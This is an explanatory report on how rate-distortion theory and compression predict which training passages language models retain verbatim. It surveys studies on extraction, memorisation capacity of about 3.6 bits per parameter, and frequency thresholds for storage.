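# What rate-distortion theory predicts about which training text language models retain verbatim

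## Memorisation, compression and the cost of accuracy

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Training adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, so that it predicts a large body of writing, the corpus, as well as it can. The model retains some passages word for word, so a user who types the opening of one can get the rest back. From most passages, it retains only some of the facts or style, or nothing that anyone can find. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, relates the number of bits used to store something to how accurately it can be recovered. The theory is relevant to language models because their weights are much too small to hold all their training text.

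*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek-AI's model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At four bytes per token, the conversion that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies to other open models, the training text comes to 132 terabytes. DeepSeek stores nearly all the model's weights at 4 bits each, so the whole model takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes, about 165 times less than the text. Small models have even less capacity relative to their training text. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 1.08 billion parameters and was trained on 5.03 trillion tokens, which is more than 4,600 tokens per parameter, compared with about 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

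Raw size exaggerates the gap between the corpus and the weights, because ordinary writing has many regularities that a good compressor can exploit. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. If DeepSeek's corpus compressed equally well, it would still take up nearly 12 terabytes, about fifteen times the size of the weights.

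A language model must therefore discard most of the detail in its training text. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compare training to making an MP3 file, which drops frequencies that people cannot hear, or a JPEG, which drops shades of colour that they barely see. A language model, however, loses detail unevenly, a correction to the comparison that Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, take from earlier legal scholarship. It can keep one page almost without loss and lose the next one entirely.

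### Prediction as code length

Most language models predict text one token at a time. Given "once upon a", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "time". A decoding rule then selects a token to add to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

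That number also determines how many bits the text needs. In arithmetic coding, an encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each token, it narrows the interval to a sub-interval whose share of the current width equals that token's probability. The code is a binary number that identifies the final interval, and a decoder with the same model can follow the same steps to recover the text.

Suppose a model gives the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. In arithmetic coding, the interval might shrink from [0, 1) to [0.5, 1), then to [0.5, 0.625), then to [0.609375, 0.625). Its final width is 1/64, and the six binary digits 100111 identify it. The text's surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, is also six bits.

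The code length equals the surprisal exactly in the example, but the rule holds closely for any text. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, show that the code need never exceed the surprisal by more than 2 bits. They also prove a converse: any efficient compressor that preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs yields a next-token predictor whose average loss is no greater than the compressor's average code length. If some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, as most cryptographers believe, the converse fails without the order condition, because some efficient compressors that scramble the order correspond to no good efficient predictor.

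Training minimises log loss, the average surprisal of the corpus. Delétang and colleagues point out that this makes training a search for the shortest code for the corpus.

Code length leaves out the size of the weights. If Llama 2 is counted as part of the compressed file, the compressed size of Wikipedia rises from 8.9% to 1,409% of the original. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by code length, also leaves out parameter size. This omission is useful for studying memorisation because the weights and the code must together specify the text, so an unexpectedly short code means that the weights supply the missing bits. For example, if a model at first gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 1/8, the code is 150 bits long. If training on that passage raises every probability to 0.99, the code shrinks to 0.7 bits, and the weights must supply the other 149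 or so.

### Memorisation, extraction and gist

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Researchers usually test for it by splitting a passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, then giving the model the prefix and comparing its output with the suffix. With greedy decoding, the result is yes or no. Probabilistic extraction multiplies the probabilities of the suffix's tokens to find how often sampling would produce the whole suffix. One common threshold is a probability of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits for the entire suffix.

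Whether a passage counts as extracted can depend on the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B is prompted with the prefix and samples from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it produces the exact suffix with probability 0.1431, or about one run in seven. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different text, so the greedy test counts the passage as not extracted.

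Near-verbatim extraction also includes continuations that match the original except for small edits, such as changed punctuation. In the *Gatsby* case, the greedy output and one other variant qualify. Together with the exact text, they have a total probability of 0.358.

Researchers count edits using measures such as Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ, and Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. One extra comma near the start shifts every later token, which can make the Hamming distance between two 50-token stretches very large, while the Levenshtein distance stays at 2 or less. Summing the probabilities of all acceptable variants is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences lie within two substitutions of a 50-token suffix. Published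 near-verbatim probabilities therefore tend to be lower bounds or estimates.

Gist is the facts, plot or meaning of a text that remain when the wording is lost. Lemley and Cooper describe two novels from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. Given a snippet of the opening, the model generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, with a 99.2% match to the reference copy. Most of the differences were formatting, or American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. Given the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote new prose in a similar style, but it named the hero, James Stark, and used his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt.

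### Why reproduction is not proof

A model can output a training text without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that asks for 2^100 and answers 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can multiply will produce those 31 digits whether or not they occurred in its corpus. Similarly, a model that can count can list the numbers from 1 to 500 in order without having memorised the list.

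A language model can exactly reproduce a sequence that occurs only once in its training data without having memorised it from that single exposure. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, does this with a list of medical abbreviations. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached the list, completes it in the same way.

Measuring memorisation requires a comparison with text the model cannot have memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public corpus. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries that postdate it. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent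 extractions could be expected without memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. The prompt also matters, because a chat model asked to repeat a text after the user copies seen and unseen text equally well.

Morris and colleagues rightly conclude that generating a text does not prove memorisation, but extraction is still evidence of it. An exact match of 50 tokens of ordinary prose is strong evidence when the model almost never produces such a match for comparable prose outside its training data.

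The comparison also reveals memorisation that extraction misses. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues matched four books in the training data with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the newer books had a probability above a limit of 10^-27 to 10^-21, depending on the pair, which corresponds to a code length of 90 to 70 bits. If a passage of that length from a training book has a clearly shorter code, the weights retain at least part of it, even though its code would have to be about 10 bits long for the passage to appear once in a thousand attempts.

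### Bits about a particular text

Counting stored bits requires two concepts from information theory, entropy and mutual information. The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the average number of bits in the best possible code for it, and H(X | Y) is the average when the decoder already has Y. The mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average number of bits saved by having Y.

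If X is the training data and W the trained weights, I(X; W) measures everything the weights contain about the data. Much of that is grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge, which other data would have taught just as well. Morris and colleagues set this part aside by giving the decoder the general regularities of the source, G, from the outset. Unintended memorisation is what the weights still add:

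H(X | G) − H(X | G, W).

These are averages over random data. For a single text, the researchers use code lengths instead. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits needed to encode the text under a reference model, which stands in for G, minus the number needed under either the reference model or the trained model, whichever is smaller. If a corpus contains a random key of 31 digits, the reference model can do no better than chance, and encoding the key takes 31 × 3.32, or about 103 bits. If the trained model gives the key a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 1 bit, so the unintended memorisation is about 102 bits. The answer to 2^100 is also 31 digits long, but it takes hardly any bits to encode under a reference model that can do arithmetic, so the difference is close to zero, even though an extraction test would treat this string and the key alike.

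The measure's accuracy depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model with much broader training data. If that data also contains a famous passage, the reference code for the passage is short and the measure understates memorisation.

The definition does, however, imply that the total unintended memorisation of independent texts cannot exceed the information in the weights. Storing information about one passage therefore leaves less capacity for others. In the same group's experiments, total capacity was only about 3.6 bits per parameter.

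### The rate-distortion function

With a limited number of bits, how accurate can storage be? Let X be an item, X̂ the version that comes back from storage, and d(X, X̂) a chosen measure of the error between them, the distortion. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂) over all storage schemes whose average distortion is at most D.

Claude Shannon proved that no scheme can achieve distortion D with fewer than R(D) bits per item. Schemes that encode many items together can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

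For some sources R(D) has a simple formula. Take items that are each one of K equally likely symbols, independent of one another, and count an error as 1 and a correct symbol as 0, so that D is the error rate. Then, for D between 0 and 1 − 1/K,

R(D) = log₂K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1),

where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Each term has a plain meaning. Perfect knowledge of the symbol takes log₂K bits. Someone who holds an unreliable copy still lacks the knowledge of whether it is wrong, worth h(D) bits, and in the fraction D of cases where it is wrong, the knowledge of which of the other K − 1 symbols is right. Storage can save exactly those bits.

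For decimal digits, K = 10, and perfect recall requires log₂10 = 3.32 bits per digit. Guessing is wrong nine times in ten, and at D = 0.9 the two subtracted terms are 0.47 and 2.85, so the storage required is zero. An error rate of 50% requires 0.74 bits, 10% requires 2.54 and 1% requires 3.21. Each further reduction in error takes more storage, from an average of less than 0.02 bits per percentage point between guessing and 50% accuracy to 0.11 bits for the last percentage point. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) bases a theorem about factual recall on this formula and gives the example of a 160-bit memory, which can hold about 48 facts with ten possible values each without error, provided that finding the right entry requires no extra bits.

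### Which errors count

These bit counts depend on the distortion measure as well as the digits. If the only error that matters is confusing odd digits with even ones, storage with zero distortion takes 1 bit per digit instead of 3.32. For text, there are several reasonable distortion measures, and the possible savings depend on which one is chosen.

Three hypothetical models have trained on the sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn on Tuesday", with each word as one token. Model A gives every word a probability of 0.6. Model B gives each of the first eight words a probability of almost 1, then spreads the last nearly evenly over the seven days of the week, with Thursday slightly more likely than the others. Model C gives nearly all its probability to "At daybreak on Tuesday the vessel sailed out of port" and one part in a trillion to the original. The table shows each model's log loss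 on the original sentence and compares its most likely output with the original by edit distance and meaning.

| Model | Log loss | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 bits | 0 words | intact |
| B | 2.8 bits | 1 word | wrong day |
| C | 40 bits | 9 words | intact |

B has the best copy by log loss, and A has the best by edit distance. A and C tie for best on a measure of meaning, and B ranks last. A rate-distortion argument about one of these measures does not automatically apply to the others.

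Conklin and colleagues use the information bottleneck instead. In this framework, a representation Z of some text X should keep only what helps predict the text that follows, Y. This means minimising I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z), where β sets the weight given to predictive information. They estimate that during training, the internal representations of OLMo 2 7B first take in more information and then slowly approach this kind of optimum. This supports the picture of training as lossy compression, but it is less useful for identifying which passages a model retains, because the measurements concern what the model computes from the text it is processing, not the information its weights store about its training text.

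Pre-training, in which a model learns from its corpus, optimises only log loss. This loss gives no credit for a synonym of the original word, so it favours exact wording wherever the weights have spare capacity. But log loss scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, whereas during generation the model relies on its own output, and one wrong word can change everything after it. This can happen even when the loss is low. Model B's code for the sentence is under 3 bits, but greedy decoding still gets the day wrong.

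## How a limited store of bits should be divided among training texts

The weights have room for only a small part of the corpus, so storing one passage leaves fewer bits for the others. To minimize loss, the best plan is to rank passages by how much loss each stored bit removes, then store them in that order until the bits run out.

### The value of a stored bit

The following derivation is this report's own, although some published theories come close to it. Let L be a passage's surprisal, in bits, under a model trained on English text that excludes the passage, and let n be the number of copies in the training data. A model that has not stored the passage incurs a loss of L bits on each copy, or nL bits in total. A model that has stored it incurs almost no loss, so storing the passage reduces the total loss by about nL bits.

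The content takes up L bits of the weights. Storage also needs an address, which is the information that ties the content to its own opening and stops it from appearing after other texts. If the address takes a bits, the value of each stored bit is

v = nL / (L + a).

The table works through three cases with an address of 20 bits.

| Surprisal L | Copies n | Bits stored, L + a | Loss saved, nL | Value per stored bit |
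|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 170 | 150 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 10 | 170 | 1,500 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 70 | 500 | 7.1 |

With ten times as many copies of a text, each stored bit saves ten times as much. Tripling the text's surprisal, L, from 50 to 150 bits raises the saving per stored bit, v, by only 24%, because L increases both the bits saved and the bits stored. If addresses took up no bits, L would cancel and v would equal the number of copies, n.

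The cancellation fails for text that is easy to predict. With ten copies and a surprisal of 5 bits, v is only 2, because most of the storage is used for the address. But a model with only general knowledge would produce such a passage about once in 32 attempts, so there is little left to store.

The 20 bits are an assumption, but two results suggest that the order of magnitude is reasonable. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) studied memories that must recognise a few stored items among a vast number of possible ones. They proved that a memory that accepts every stored item and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the rest needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per item, which is about 20 bits when ε is one in a million. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of bits needed to list which questions a memory covers, and it comes to about 21 bits per question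 if the memory covers one possible question in a million. Neither result deals with reciting prose, where the opening of the passage serves as the address.

A crowded memory can also use shorter addresses and make more false matches. Each doubling of the false-match rate saves one bit per item. Guo and Li prove that, under log loss, the best use of a limited memory in their setting is to assign high confidence to every true item and equally high confidence to some false ones.

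Addresses also make it more efficient to store whole passages than fragments. Two half-stored passages of 150 bits each need two addresses, so they take up 190 bits and save 150 bits per copy. One complete passage saves the same amount but takes up only 170 bits. Without addresses, both arrangements would give the same log loss, but an extraction test would still distinguish them. A passage with 75 of its 150 bits missing has a probability of 2⁻⁷⁵, so nobody will ever see the model produce it. This may partly explain why a model can retain one page almost perfectly and lose the next.

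Suppose the last passage that fits into the weights has a value of v\* per bit. Another passage then earns a place only if

n > v\* (1 + a/L).

If v\* is 6, a passage of 150 bits needs 7 copies and a passage of 50 bits needs 9. The cutoff v\* rises when there is more training text for the same number of weights, and it falls when the model has more weights.

The formula treats passages as independent, though real texts quote each other and share stock phrases. It also assumes what Wang and colleagues call selective allocation, in which a memory stores some items and leaves out others instead of giving every item a smaller share of the bits. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of text, does not rank passages. The formula therefore describes the best possible use of capacity, and training may fall well short of it.

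### Whether the weights are free

Statisticians have long used the minimum description length principle to choose between models. It selects the model that minimizes the sum of the model's own description length and the length of the data encoded with it. Under this rule, storing a passage is worthwhile only if nL is greater than L + a. Text that appears once never qualifies, because storing it saves L bits but uses L + a. A second copy is usually enough to make storage worthwhile. With two copies of the 150-bit passage, storage would save 300 bits and use 170.

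In training, by contrast, storing bits in the weights carries no penalty, up to the fixed size of the model. The one-off passage in the table, with a value of 0.88 per bit, is worth storing as long as nothing more valuable could fill the same space. Once the weights are full, it is among the first things dropped.

In practice, storing information carries a small penalty, because developers commonly add regularisation, such as a term that discourages large weights. Guo and Li give the resulting pressure against pure memorisation as one reason why the memory available for random facts can be much smaller than a model's parameter count suggests. Their other reason is that grammar and reasoning use the same memory and reduce the loss more than random facts do.

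A small model trained on trillions of tokens should run out of capacity early. A large model trained on a small data set may never run out, so it could store every passage that appears only once without taking bits from other text. One model could therefore retain a document that another does not, even if the document appeared exactly once in the training data of both.

### Competition with the rest of the corpus

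Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derive the closest published result to the value-per-bit formula in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They treat a well-trained language model as an ideal learner with a fixed capacity, and compare its task to packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most per unit of space. For facts that all occur with the same frequency p, they prove that each stored bit lowers the loss by p, however many bits each fact contains. This matches the formula above when a = 0.

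Gu and colleagues then consider how a model should divide its capacity M between the facts and ordinary web text. The loss on web text falls roughly as M^(−α), so the reduction in loss from one more bit of web text falls roughly as M^(−(α+1)). In a small model, that reduction is larger than the one from using the bit on a rare fact, so the ideal learner stores none of the rare facts. As the model grows, the benefit of storing more web detail falls below a rare fact's frequency, and the fact becomes worth storing. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

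To test this, the group wrote 10,000 fictional biographies, divided them into 100 sets that appeared at different frequencies, and mixed them into educational web text at 1% of the total. They then found the frequency below which models of each size recalled less than 80% of the facts. This threshold should fall as a power of model size, and they used the loss on web text to predict an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19. The match is good for a theory that includes nothing about training except capacity.

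The competition can also produce abrupt failures. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text. The model recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. When they trained a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero with biographies at 30% of the mixture but reached 80% with biographies at 40%.

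One remedy was to delete some of the biographies at random. When the researchers deleted 44% of the larger set, each remaining biography recurred more often, and the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 39.81%. When they deleted only 37.5%, accuracy was still near zero. The difficulty of the biographies can't easily explain this, since the deletions were random. Accuracy depended on how often each biography appeared relative to everything else in the mixture.

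These experiments tested whether models could recall facts, such as a person's birth city, rather than exact wording. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were in a new order and used newly chosen templates. The results support the idea of a frequency threshold, but they do not establish how many times an identical passage must appear in training before a model can recite it.

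### From grammar to noise

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly in what order a model should learn the different kinds of regularity in language as it grows. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. One way to write such a program is as a two-part code, with a description of a model followed by the data encoded with that model. For a language model, the weights and architecture make up the model description, and the surprisal of the corpus is the length of the encoded data.

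The Kolmogorov structure function shows how the second part shrinks as the first part grows. For data X and a model description of at most k bits, it is

h(k) = the minimum of −log₂ P(X) over all models P that k bits can describe.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a string in three segments. The first alternates between 0 and 1, the second has a 1 in every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. A very short model description can capture the alternation, so h drops at once. h then stays flat until the description is long enough for a program that generates primes, when it drops again. A longer description can still memorise the random segment, but each bit added to the model removes only about one bit from the encoded data, so the total no longer gets shorter. Under minimum description length, the model would stop growing there, whereas training continues for as long as the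 weights have room.

Applied to language, the same reasoning puts syntax first, because it recurs in nearly every sentence, followed by widely repeated facts, rarer facts, and finally noise. Pan and colleagues count different wordings of the same fact as noise, unless a wording is quoted so widely that it becomes a regularity itself. The text of a common software licence would fall under this exception, but the wording of one blogger's explanation of it would count as noise.

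For facts, Pan and colleagues solve an allocation problem much like the one above. They assume that the k-th most common fact occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−s), for some s greater than 1, and divide C bits among the facts to minimise the frequency-weighted error. The best division gives no bits to any fact beyond a certain rank, however often it appears in the training data, and that rank grows in proportion to C. The minimum frequency at which a fact gets any bits therefore falls as C^(−s), while the remaining loss falls as C^(−(s−1)). The two exponents differ by one, as they do in the theory of Gu and colleagues, who make different assumptions about the data. The weakest step is probably the assumption that a fact's error falls exponentially with the bits it receives, which Pan and colleagues justify mainly by analogy with a standard result for Gaussian random variables.

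Their experiment used profiles of 400,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including date of birth, university and employer. Some people appeared far more often than others, according to a power law. The researchers wrote the profiles using 50 templates for each type of information, which gave 1.45 billion tokens. They trained models with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on four passes through the data.

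A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, and more passes over the data did not help. Larger models could recall rarer facts. The order of learning within a single training run also fitted the theory. At first, the loss fell for all the people, however often they appeared, as the models learned the sentence patterns their profiles shared. After that, it fell soonest for the people who appeared most often.

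The researchers also ran a version in which everyone appeared equally often. Accuracy on most attributes stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose sharply. This result fits the idea of an ideal allocator less well. An ideal allocator with too little capacity would store some of the people and ignore the rest, so accuracy would rise steadily with model size. Pan and colleagues argue that no person stood out, so there was no basis for storing some people before others. If they are right, training is good at favouring frequent text over rare text but bad at selecting which texts to store when all are equally frequent.

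A person's university major, which had few possible values, was also easier to learn than attributes with more variety. Models that had learned almost nothing else reached about 7% accuracy on the employer's city, but only because they gave the most common answer, New York, which was correct for 7% of the entries.

### The case for memorising rare examples

The accounts above treat one-off text as the least valuable thing a model can store. Under a rival line of theory, a learner sometimes has to memorise such examples to predict accurately, including some that turn out to be useless.

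Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers classifiers, which assign labels to examples. Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains a single picture of an unusual species. If the species is merely uncommon, more pictures of it will turn up later, and a classifier that did not learn from the first one will mislabel them. If the species is so rare that it will never turn up again, memorising its label does not improve accuracy. These two cases cannot be told apart from one picture, so a classifier must memorise the labels in both to come close to the best possible accuracy.

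Feldman counts a label as memorised if the classifier is much more likely to get it right when that example is in the training data than when it is not. His theorem gives a lower bound on the error added by failing to memorise one-offs, which are examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation (a species, for instance) in the training data. Each one-off that the classifier gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In his example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A classifier that fits none of them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points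 above the best achievable.

The argument has three main conditions. Subpopulations that are each expected to appear about once in the data set must together make up a substantial share of the data. The rest of the data must not reveal their labels, and seeing one member of a subpopulation must help classify the others. The theorem is also about labels, which take only a few bits each, so a classifier could memorise every label without being able to reproduce any of the photographs.

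*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to whole examples. One of its tasks is a simplified form of language modelling in which each subpopulation has its own random string of bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly with errors. The learner must later predict the next bit when the string is cut off at a different point. Any bit in the training example might be the one the learner needs, so a learner that has seen only one example from a subpopulation must keep nearly all of it, although most of those bits will never matter.

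For tasks like this, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy, however it is trained, must encode almost everything about a large subset of its training examples. This information is specific to the sample, so knowing the true source of the data would not reveal it. In experiments on synthetic data, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered an average of more than 97% of the bits in one-off examples.

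These results require a data set in which a constant fraction of the examples are one-offs, and the proofs assume that subpopulations are independent. The group concedes that independence is a significant simplification for natural language, but expects weaker versions of the results to hold without it. Memorisation also becomes less necessary as the data set grows. With N equally common subpopulations, a sample several times larger than N log N will probably contain no one-offs, and a much smaller model can then perform the task. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, it is unclear how far results showing that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical data sets.

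Feldman's and Brown's theorems conflict with rate-distortion theory less than they seem to, because they describe what near-optimal accuracy requires when the learner has as much memory as it needs. A model whose weights are much smaller than its training text cannot meet that requirement across its whole corpus, so it has to leave some examples out. τ₁ suggests how much priority to give examples that appear only once. In Feldman's Zipf example, a subpopulation that has appeared once is expected to appear 0.47 times in a new sample of the same size. Storing a one-off therefore has some value, but much less than storing something that appears ten times.

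Under minimum description length, text that appears only once is never worth storing. Feldman's argument, by contrast, gives a reason to store it whenever the model has room. Ordinary training also favors storing it, because it does not penalize information stored in the weights. On either account, a model with spare capacity can hold unique text without any fault in its training.

### Compression in activations

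Conklin and colleagues' evidence for compression does not show which documents a model keeps, because it comes from the model's activations rather than its weights. Activations are the temporary values a network computes while it processes a text, and the researchers measured them on 10,000 samples of web text.

The method also cannot distinguish individual documents. Most long contexts occur only once, which makes their statistics impossible to estimate, so Conklin and colleagues grouped contexts by sequences of at most four tokens. A model that could reproduce one of the samples in full might get the same score as a model that had never been trained on it. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 approached the theoretical optimum during training, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not. This difference is in how efficiently the models represent the text they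 are given, and it does not imply that the smallest model stored fewer or different documents.

### Six predictions

Applied to the weights, the compression view makes six predictions about what a language model retains.

1. **Retention rises with the number of copies, and the threshold falls as models grow.** The value of a stored bit is nearly proportional to n, and extra capacity lowers the cutoff v\*. A larger model should therefore retain everything that a smaller one does from the same data, along with passages that have fewer copies. It would count against the theory if large and small models needed the same number of copies.

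2. **The total number of stored bits has a ceiling proportional to the number of parameters.** All the other predictions about competition depend on this one. If the ceiling is real, a model trained on more and more random data should store a growing number of bits, then level off, and doubling its parameters should double the level. The figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues is an estimate of this ceiling.

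3. **Dilution lowers verbatim retention.** Added text brings new passages that compete for space, and it also gives grammar and common facts more occurrences, which makes the bits spent on them more valuable. Both effects raise v\*, so a passage with a fixed number of copies can drop below the cutoff. In a model with plenty of spare capacity, dilution should have little effect.

4. **One-off unpredictable text is lost once capacity is full.** With n = 1, a stored bit is worth less than 1, which puts random strings and unique passages at the bottom of the ranking. Before the weights fill up, the same text can survive. A full model that kept many one-off passages while losing comparable passages with ten copies would contradict the prediction.

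5. **Wording is lost before meaning and style.** Suppose 200 articles report the same fact, each in its own words. If the fact takes 30 bits and its address 20, it has 200 occurrences and each stored bit is worth 120. If one article's choice of words takes another 40 bits, it has a single occurrence and each stored bit is worth 0.67. Style recurs even more widely, across everything in a genre. The gap closes for text that people nearly always copy exactly, such as a prayer or a legal notice, because the wording then recurs as often as the meaning.

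6. **At equal copies, low-surprisal text becomes exact first.** To reach the common extraction threshold of about 10 bits, a passage that starts at 150 needs 140 bits of storage, and one that starts at 50 needs 40. If training adds bits to both at a similar pace, the more predictable passage gets there first, much as the university majors did in Pan and colleagues' experiment. This is the least secure of the six. If training instead stored whole passages in strict order of value, the less predictable one would come slightly ahead, at 8.8 per bit against 7.1.

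## How many bits models store: experiments on random data

Testing whether stored bits have a ceiling (prediction 2) requires data that a model can predict only by storing it, such as random strings. Suppose a computer picks every token independently from a list of 2,048, each equally likely. Neither earlier tokens nor other strings help predict the next token, so even the best code for new strings needs an average of 11 bits per token. If a trained model encodes its training strings in fewer bits, the saving must come from information about them in the weights.

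Tan, Du and Feng (2026) checked this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* using 1,024 random 704-bit strings that their models had not been trained on. The apparent saving stayed below 0.25 bits per string.

### A plateau near 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, which contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits each. They trained GPT-2 architecture models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch on data sets of many sizes. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. For a data set of N strings, the number of stored bits is 704N minus the total code length under the trained model.

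Models completely stored data sets that were small enough to fit. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits stored levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. The researchers defined a model's capacity as the most bits it stored from any one data set.

Capacity rose in proportion to model size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Among the four-layer models, for example, capacity rose from 3.75 million to 13.0 million bits as the parameter count rose from 1.06 million to 3.70 million, so both grew about 3.5 times. Across individual combinations of depth and width, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

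These models used 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training used almost none of the added precision for storage. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights.

They also tested whether they could use the constant to predict new results. They fixed the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. They predicted that a model would store the whole data set if it fitted, and otherwise as much as its capacity allowed. The average error was 1.7%.

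In another check, enlarging the vocabulary from 128 to 2,048 tokens added about 246,000 parameters to the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. Capacity rose by 0.9 million bits, or about 3.7 bits per added parameter, so the embedding table stored information about as efficiently as the rest of the network.

The largest of these models had about 20 million parameters. Applying the constant to a model with 8 billion parameters, 400 times as many, assumes that the linear trend continues.

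### Why other experiments find different constants

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage of random facts instead of random strings. They used fictional biographies written from templates, like those in the experiments of Gu, Pan and their colleagues. Each person's random attributes contain 47.6 bits. They counted only information about names and attributes, because the phrases around them are easy to predict. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

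An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in any wording. The same biography text rarely appeared twice in training, so the 2 bits measure stored facts, not exact text. In another version of the experiment, each person had one fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times in training. Capacity was slightly lower, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the model using some bits for sentence structure.

Rounding the weights of trained models to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model trained with 4-bit weights from the start might store more.

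Tan and colleagues used the same random strings as Morris and colleagues to study LoRA adapters. LoRA customises a model by training a small set of new weights, the adapter, while leaving the original weights frozen. A 2.2-million-parameter model stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained, while adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Much of the difference came from where the adapter was placed. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter. The one in the attention layers, which carry information between positions, stored 2.03.

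A bottleneck outside the adapter can also lower its measured capacity. On a frozen network with random weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output layer could not give any token a probability much above 2%. Adding a single trainable number to scale the output raised the adapter's storage to 3.23 bits per parameter.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. They studied grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. Their two-layer models received four tokens and had to recall a random label, and only the label counted towards storage.

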